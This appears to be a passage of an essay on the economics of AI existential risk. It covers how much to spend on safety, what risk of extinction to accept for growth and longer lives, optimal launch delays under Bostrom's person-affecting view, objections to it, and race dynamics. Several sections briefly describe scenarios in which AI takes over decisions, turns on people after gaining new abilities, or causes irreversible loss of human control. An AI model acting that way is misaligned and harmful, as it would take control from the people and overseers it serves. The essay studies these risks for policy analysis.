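As an illustration, suppose halving the removable risk takes a year of world GDP, and the United States produces a quarter of it. If Americans act alone and count only their own lives, their best spending under Jones's equation falls from 15.8% to 1.5%. AI companies face a similar problem. Jones told Gilson that each company can reason that the race will go on without it and that it may be more careful than its rivals. He suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research and adopting international controls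 like those on nuclear weapons.

Chevalier uses defence against asteroids to show what governments pay in practice. She estimates that American efforts cost at most $3 billion and lowered the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out the country's population by about one in 80,000. That is roughly $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the value Jones uses. Public indifference probably doesn't explain the low spending, since 60% of Americans in a 2023 poll wanted asteroid defence to be one of NASA's top priorities.

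Spending may be low because people don't regard extinction as being as bad as the sum of everyone's deaths, or because they find small probabilities hard to judge and so put little pressure on governments. Chevalier does not choose between these explanations. Governments can simply spend too little, so the low spending does not refute Jones. It shows that the value agencies place on a life in road safety is a poor guide to how much they will spend to reduce the risk of extinction.

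### Present spending

Shulman and Thornley estimate that less than $100 million a year is spent on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. They rely partly on Ord's estimate of $10 million to $50 million for the whole world in 2020, so their figure is probably too low by now. In most of his simulations, Jones recommends spending at least 1% of GDP, which is more than $310 billion for the United States. Even if spending has since grown to $1 billion, it would have to rise more than 300-fold to reach that amount.

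Lashkari puts American spending on limiting climate change at 0.6 to 1.2% of GDP and investment in AI at about 1%. Jones's minimum would therefore have matched all American investment in AI at the time, and his baseline would have been about 16 times as much. Chevalier noted in September 2025 that Congress and the President had maintained funding for asteroid defence in the 2026 budget while cutting government spending on AI risk.

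## When to deploy advanced AI, and at what risk

Defending the Earth against asteroids costs little besides money, but slowing down advanced AI may also mean giving up faster growth and longer lives. A planner then has to decide how large a chance of extinction to accept in return for those benefits, and how long to wait for the danger to fall.

Let V₀ be the value of the future if nobody ever deploys the technology, and V₁ its value if somebody deploys it and all goes well. If deployment has a one-time chance p of causing extinction, deploying now is better than never deploying when

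(1 − p) V₁ > V₀

The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − V₀/V₁. Discounting lowers both values, so it changes this limit only when it lowers one by a larger proportion than the other.

### Growth against extinction

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, imagines a planner who can run an advanced AI for T years and then switch it off. While the AI runs, consumption per head grows at a rate g and humanity faces an extinction hazard of M a year. To keep the problem simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which survivors consume the same amount forever. The expected welfare of a population of N people is then

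e^(−MT) × N × u(c) / δ, with c = c₀e^(gT)

Another year of AI raises consumption by a proportion g and risks losing everything with probability M. The planner stops when the two balance:

u(c) / (u′(c)c) = g / M

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. N and δ cancel because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

The working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption per head, and assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year. If the extinction risk from AI is 1% a year, the ratio of growth to risk (g/M) is 10, so the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten times yearly consumption.

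| η | Years of running AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the hazard is 2% a year, g/M is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on at any η in the table. Jones made up both hazards for illustration, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

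The results depend so heavily on η because welfare has a ceiling only when η is above 1. With η = 2, if a year of life is worth 6 today, infinite consumption raises it only to 7. A planner offered infinite consumption at once should therefore accept an extinction risk of at most one in seven, or 14%. With η = 3, the ceiling is 6.5 and the limit is 8%. With η = 1, there is no ceiling, and any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable.

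Jones adds that poorer people have more reason to accept the risk. With η = 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years' consumption to someone who consumes half the average, so a planner acting for such people would run the AI for a while even at a hazard of 2%.

The limits of 14% and 8% assume that consumption would stay constant without AI. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, notes that ordinary growth would make later generations richer anyway, which matters more to a patient planner. In an illustrative case where η is 2 and consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI, the highest acceptable risk for immediate infinite consumption is 7% when δ is 2%, 5% when δ is 1%, and only 0.7% when δ is 0.1%. A patient planner accepts less risk because nearly everyone the planner counts will be rich with or without AI.

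### When AI also lengthens lives

The ceiling on how good a year can be does not limit how many years people live. If AI helps to cure diseases, the years of life it adds can directly offset the years that extinction would take away. Jones finds that such gains can make large risks acceptable even when η is 2 or more.

Suppose people have a 1% chance of dying each year and discount their own later years by a further 1% a year. The value of a life is yearly welfare divided by the sum of these rates. If AI halves the death rate, the sum falls from 2% to 1.5% and each life is worth a third more. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting, assuming no growth or medical progress without AI.

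| Benefit of AI | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite consumption | 14% | 8% |
| Half the death rate | 25% | 25% |
| Both | 36% | 31% |

People who did not discount their own later years would accept a 50% risk to halve the death rate. The weight on later generations makes no difference here because they would live longer too, so the weight multiplies V₀ and V₁ equally. But this holds only if AI is the only way to lengthen lives. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate within fifty years, most later generations would gain nothing from taking the risk, and a patient planner would again be more cautious than an impatient one.

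### Safety work during a pause

In Jones's model, the planner can't make the AI safer. Houlden adds that option to a version with 30% growth while the AI runs, 2% growth otherwise, and an initial hazard of 1% a year. A six-month pause for safety research lowers the hazard to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises welfare only if η is low and either the discount rate is low or the hazard falls to 0.9%. At best, it raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27%. In the other cases, it delays growth that an impatient planner wants soon, and losses reach about 0.4%.

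Houlden then lets the planner choose the length of the pause. If the hazard falls by about 10% for each year of waiting, a 5-year pause brings it to 0.6% and a 13-year pause to 0.27%. Lower discount rates favoured much longer pauses, but only when η was low. In August 2025 Houlden reported that a coding error had affected these last results and that correcting it revealed further worthwhile pauses. The original table therefore probably understates the case for waiting.

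### Extinction now or extinction later

People who work on AI risk often write p(doom) for the chance that AI causes human extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) compares several futures in which AI takes over society's most important decisions. In the best one, the AI shares human goals and runs a fully automated economy that grows as fast as its stock of computers and robots. In others, humanity dies out, either immediately or much later. Late extinction may come from a danger that built up unnoticed, or from an AI that turns on people after gaining new information or a new ability.

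Growiec and Prettner find that a planner with a realistic aversion to risk would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction. If nobody can eliminate this risk, the planner may prefer not to develop advanced AI. Greater wealth can outweigh the risk of extinction only if welfare has no upper limit, and even then the planner would pay substantial amounts for safety.

The timing of extinction determines how much discounting matters. Suppose η is 2, AI immediately raises the value of a year of life from 6 to its ceiling of 7, and humanity would otherwise be safe and no richer. The table gives the most danger that a planner would accept in three forms. (The calculations are illustrative and do not come from Growiec and Prettner.)

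| δ | One-time risk at the start | Lasting hazard per year | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 14% | 0.25% | 130 years from now |
| 0.1% | 14% | 0.017% | 1,950 years from now |
| 0 | 14% | None | Never |

An immediate risk threatens the whole future, so δ cancels out. A later extinction leaves the early years intact, and a planner with a high δ cares mostly about those years. With δ at 1.5% a year, the planner would accept an AI that made everybody slightly better off but was certain to kill all their descendants after 130 years. With δ at zero, the planner would accept no lasting hazard if humanity were otherwise safe, because a small yearly improvement cannot compensate for the loss of an endless future. If the planner, still with δ at zero, expects a hazard of 0.1% a year without AI, the limits are the same as in the second row.

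### Forty years or 1,400

In the models so far, a planner counts later generations. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the person-affecting view and considers only people already alive. He compares superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. On average, people alive today have about 40 years left. If superintelligence held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately therefore increases life expectancy when

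(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%.

If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Discounting also lowers it, because most of the 1,400 years are far away. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, 1 in 40, and m₁ the chance after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. If the quality of life stays the same, the limit is 1 − (m₁ + δ)/(m₀ + δ). The table also shows the limit if life afterwards is twice as good. (The calculations apply Bostrom's assumptions.)

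| δ | Life afterwards as good as now | Life afterwards twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 99% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 80% |
| 3% | 44% | 72% |

People may also consider a life ten times as long to be less than ten times as valuable. With the curvature that Bostrom takes from health economics, the limits in the middle column fall to about 93%, 50% and 35%.

Launching advanced AI may be premature even if it would increase life expectancy, since waiting could make it safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk of launching falls by a constant percentage each year while people continue to die of ordinary causes. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people who don't discount the future should wait almost nine years, until it reaches 32%. Bostrom finds that long delays are best only when the initial risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate rate, because a long wait is unnecessary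 if progress is very fast and pointless if it is very slow.

### How impatience can delay a launch or hasten it

Suppose everyone is ready to launch and considers waiting a little longer. Let r be the rate at which the risk falls. Waiting stops being worthwhile when

r × p × V₁ = (m₀ + δ) × [(1 − p)V₁ − V₀]

The left side is the value of the extra safety. The expression in square brackets is the net benefit of launching now instead of never. Postponing the launch reduces the value of that benefit at a yearly rate of m₀ + δ, because people may die before the launch and would rather have the benefit sooner.

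A higher δ increases the loss from postponing any given benefit, which favours an early launch, but it also shrinks the benefit. If AI only makes life longer, all the extra years come after people would otherwise have died, so heavy discounting leaves V₁ only slightly above V₀. In this case the second effect always outweighs the first, so more impatient people wait longer for a safer launch.

If AI also makes life much better, part of the benefit begins on the day it launches, so discounting can't make that part negligible. The benefit lost by waiting then matters more, and impatient people launch sooner. The next table gives the best delay, calculated from Bostrom's formulas, when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year.

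| δ | Life afterwards as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 years | 8.5 years | 8.3 years |
| 1.5% | 12.3 years | 6.8 years | 3.4 years |
| 3% | 15.3 years | 5.7 years | 0.5 years |

Rearranging the condition shows that impatience hastens the launch when life afterwards is more than 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/r times as good as life before, and delays it below that threshold. The threshold is about 1.5 if the risk falls by 5% a year and 3.4 if it falls by 1% a year. Two people who agree on δ can therefore disagree about whether a higher δ favours an earlier launch, because they expect life after AI to be better by different amounts.

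Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after researchers have built the dangerous system, when they can study it and use its abilities in their work. He expects progress to slow after a year or so, once they have solved the easier problems. In most of his scenarios, it is therefore best to pause for a few months or years between building the system and deploying it widely. Using safety tests to decide when to launch can work better than setting a fixed date, provided that developers launch sooner when the system passes and wait when it fails.

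### Grandchildren and grandparents

People of different ages want different launch dates. In an illustrative case where the risk again falls by 5% a year and neither person discounts, a grandmother with 10 years left would launch immediately at any risk below 66%, while a grandchild with 60 years left would do so only at a risk below 23%. If each cares about the other's years as much as their own, both have a limit of 53%, so the grandmother becomes more cautious and the grandchild less so. Bostrom concludes that the effects of such care may roughly cancel out across the population. He adds that giving priority to the worst off would favour earlier dates, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose.

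Preferences about the launch date that people hold for each other's sake can cancel out only among people who are alive. A grandmother may want a later launch for the sake of great-grandchildren who have not been born, but they cannot offset her preference by wanting an earlier launch for her sake.

Even modest concern for people not yet born changes the answer. Suppose that, if humanity survives, there will be 100,000 further years of life for each person now alive, with or without AI. If those years count in full and nobody discounts, the totals are 101,400 years after a successful launch and 100,040 without one. The highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 1.3%. If the later years have a tenth of the weight of present people's years, it is 12%, and if they have a hundredth, 57%. (This extends Bostrom's calculation, which leaves later people out.)

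Never launching superintelligence may also be dangerous. If humanity without it has a 10% chance of dying out before those 100,000 years begin, and superintelligence would remove that danger, the highest acceptable risk from launching rises from 1.3% to about 11%. Other dangers also reduce how long it is worth waiting. If the later years are counted in full and the launch risk falls by 5% a year, another year's delay is worthwhile until that risk reaches about 0.65%, compared with 32% for people who care only about the living. If each year of waiting also carries a 0.1% chance of extinction from other causes, the 0.65% threshold rises to 2.5%, and if that chance is 1%, it rises to 17%. The dispute over whether humanity is passing through a time of perils therefore also affects when to launch. Whether superintelligence would remove the other dangers is a separate assumption, and a world that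 could reduce them by ordinary means would have less reason to hurry.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the statistician Olle Häggström argues that Bostrom's paper encourages recklessness. He objects that it leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work, and that analysing them later will be no use if a premature launch kills everyone first. He also objects that it measures how well people's lives go rather than what they want. Many people alive today care about what happens after their deaths, so even a calculation restricted to them should include that wish. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000, though he cites no survey. He argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition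 Bostrom does not discuss.

Bostrom says openly that his analysis is restricted to existing people, and writes that it does not by itself support any particular policy. In reply to critics, he has also said that he regards the person-affecting view as only one part of a more plausible mixture of views. That is a fair defence of working out what the view implies, but 97% is still not a useful guide for anyone who also cares about later people, as the fall to 1.3% shows.

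Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom allows p to stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The rule then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Hardly anyone would accept the second offer, yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could rebuild. The critic argues that the rule should not accept the first offer when even the second, which is better, is monstrous.

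Bostrom replied that a launch stops raising life expectancy at a 97% risk, but that he does not call this level of risk acceptable, and that his later models add some of the factors the simple one omits. He also thinks that deliberately killing randomly chosen people may differ morally from allowing a technology to go ahead. A lottery also leaves some people dead and others with centuries to live, which matters to those who care about equal outcomes, even though everyone has the same chance. These replies explain why someone might reject the massacre and still accept the gamble. In making them, Bostrom also concedes that life expectancy alone cannot settle the question, since both offers have the same effect on it.

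The safest length of delay also depends partly on whether medicine can lengthen life without superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that medicine would soon slow ageing by 90%, they could wait 50 years for a safer launch at less risk than they now face by waiting 10.

### Whether faster growth lowers the total risk

Bostrom weighs the deaths that a delay would cause, but speed may also affect the total danger to humanity. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020, and later with Philip Trammell, that faster growth can improve humanity's chances of surviving in the long run even if it raises the danger at first. People in their model spend more on safety as they grow richer, so faster growth can shorten the period in which they have dangerous technology but are unwilling to pay for protection.

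Suppose this period would last 100 years, with a hazard of 0.5% a year. Humanity would survive it with a probability of 61%. If technology and wealth advance twice as fast and the yearly hazard stays the same, the period lasts 50 years and the probability is 78%. But if the greater speed triples the yearly hazard, the probability falls to 47%. (The figures are illustrative.)

The argument works best for dangers that accumulate with time, such as the yearly chance of nuclear war. Other dangers come from individual advances, such as training a more powerful AI whose behaviour nobody can predict. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies this distinction to AI. Slowing down adds months during which existing models can do harm, and it makes the next advance safer only if safety researchers use the extra time well.

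The more impatient a growing society is, the later it starts to pay for safety and the longer it remains exposed to catastrophic risk. Suppose η is 2, consumption grows by 2% a year, and safety measures become worthwhile once the future is worth 1,000 years of current consumption. As a rough estimate, let the value of the future be the value of a current year of life divided by δ. If a year of life is now worth six years of consumption, a planner with a δ of 0.5% starts immediately, one with a δ of 1% starts in 23 years, and one with a δ of 2% starts in 55 years. Doubling the growth rate would halve the last two delays.

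When society spends too little on safety, faster growth can therefore partly substitute for patience. A patient planner who could pay for safety now would have less need for faster growth. Growth also fails as a substitute if a more powerful technology arrives before the wealth that would have paid for protection, which is a particular worry with AI.

### Developers and states in a race

No planner controls when AI arrives. A company's leaders may gain profit, influence or glory from being first. Liability law can make the company pay for an ordinary accident, but it cannot make the company weigh the loss of everyone's future, because nobody would be left to sue after extinction.

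Suppose a developer could launch today at a 30% risk of extinction or wait a year and launch at 20%. If it waits, there is an 80% chance that a rival launches first. A rival whose system has a 30% risk reduces the benefit of waiting from ten percentage points to two. If the rival's system has a 40% risk, waiting raises the expected risk to 36%, so even a developer who wants to save humanity has a reason to go first. The rival can reason in the same way, and both may launch although both would prefer that everyone waited. (The probabilities are illustrative.)

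Growiec and Prettner describe similar pressure among companies that use AI. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that lets faster machines decide. Firms may therefore give up control even though all of them would rather keep it.

Rival states share much of the danger. A government that cares only about its own citizens would set the same launch-or-never limit as one that cares about everyone alive, as long as its citizens face the same risks and benefits as other people. It has a reason to hurry if it expects the winner to gain most of the benefits or fears domination by a rival. In that case, a lower δ may not slow it down, since domination could also last a long time.

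A lead over competitors gives a country some room to wait. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped. Gan asks whether a regulator can keep the monthly risk near 1% without delaying any advance by more than a year. In a scenario based on the group's judgements, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. A laboratory could instead put all its computing power into safety research first, then follow its original development path. If its computing power quadruples in a year, it can repeat that path with an eighth of its capacity instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety.

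If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to meet both limits, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. No plan can meet both if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. Nobody has measured how productive it is, so a regulator who promises both a low risk and a short delay may have to break one of the promises.

An agreement between rivals could make waiting worthwhile even without a large lead. In the example of the two developers, the risk falls to 20% if both wait. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. He warns that a pause could also drive work into secret programmes, strengthen military control of AI or become permanent. Even a planner who is sure that waiting is best therefore has to consider which developers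 would pause, who would inspect them and how the pause would end.
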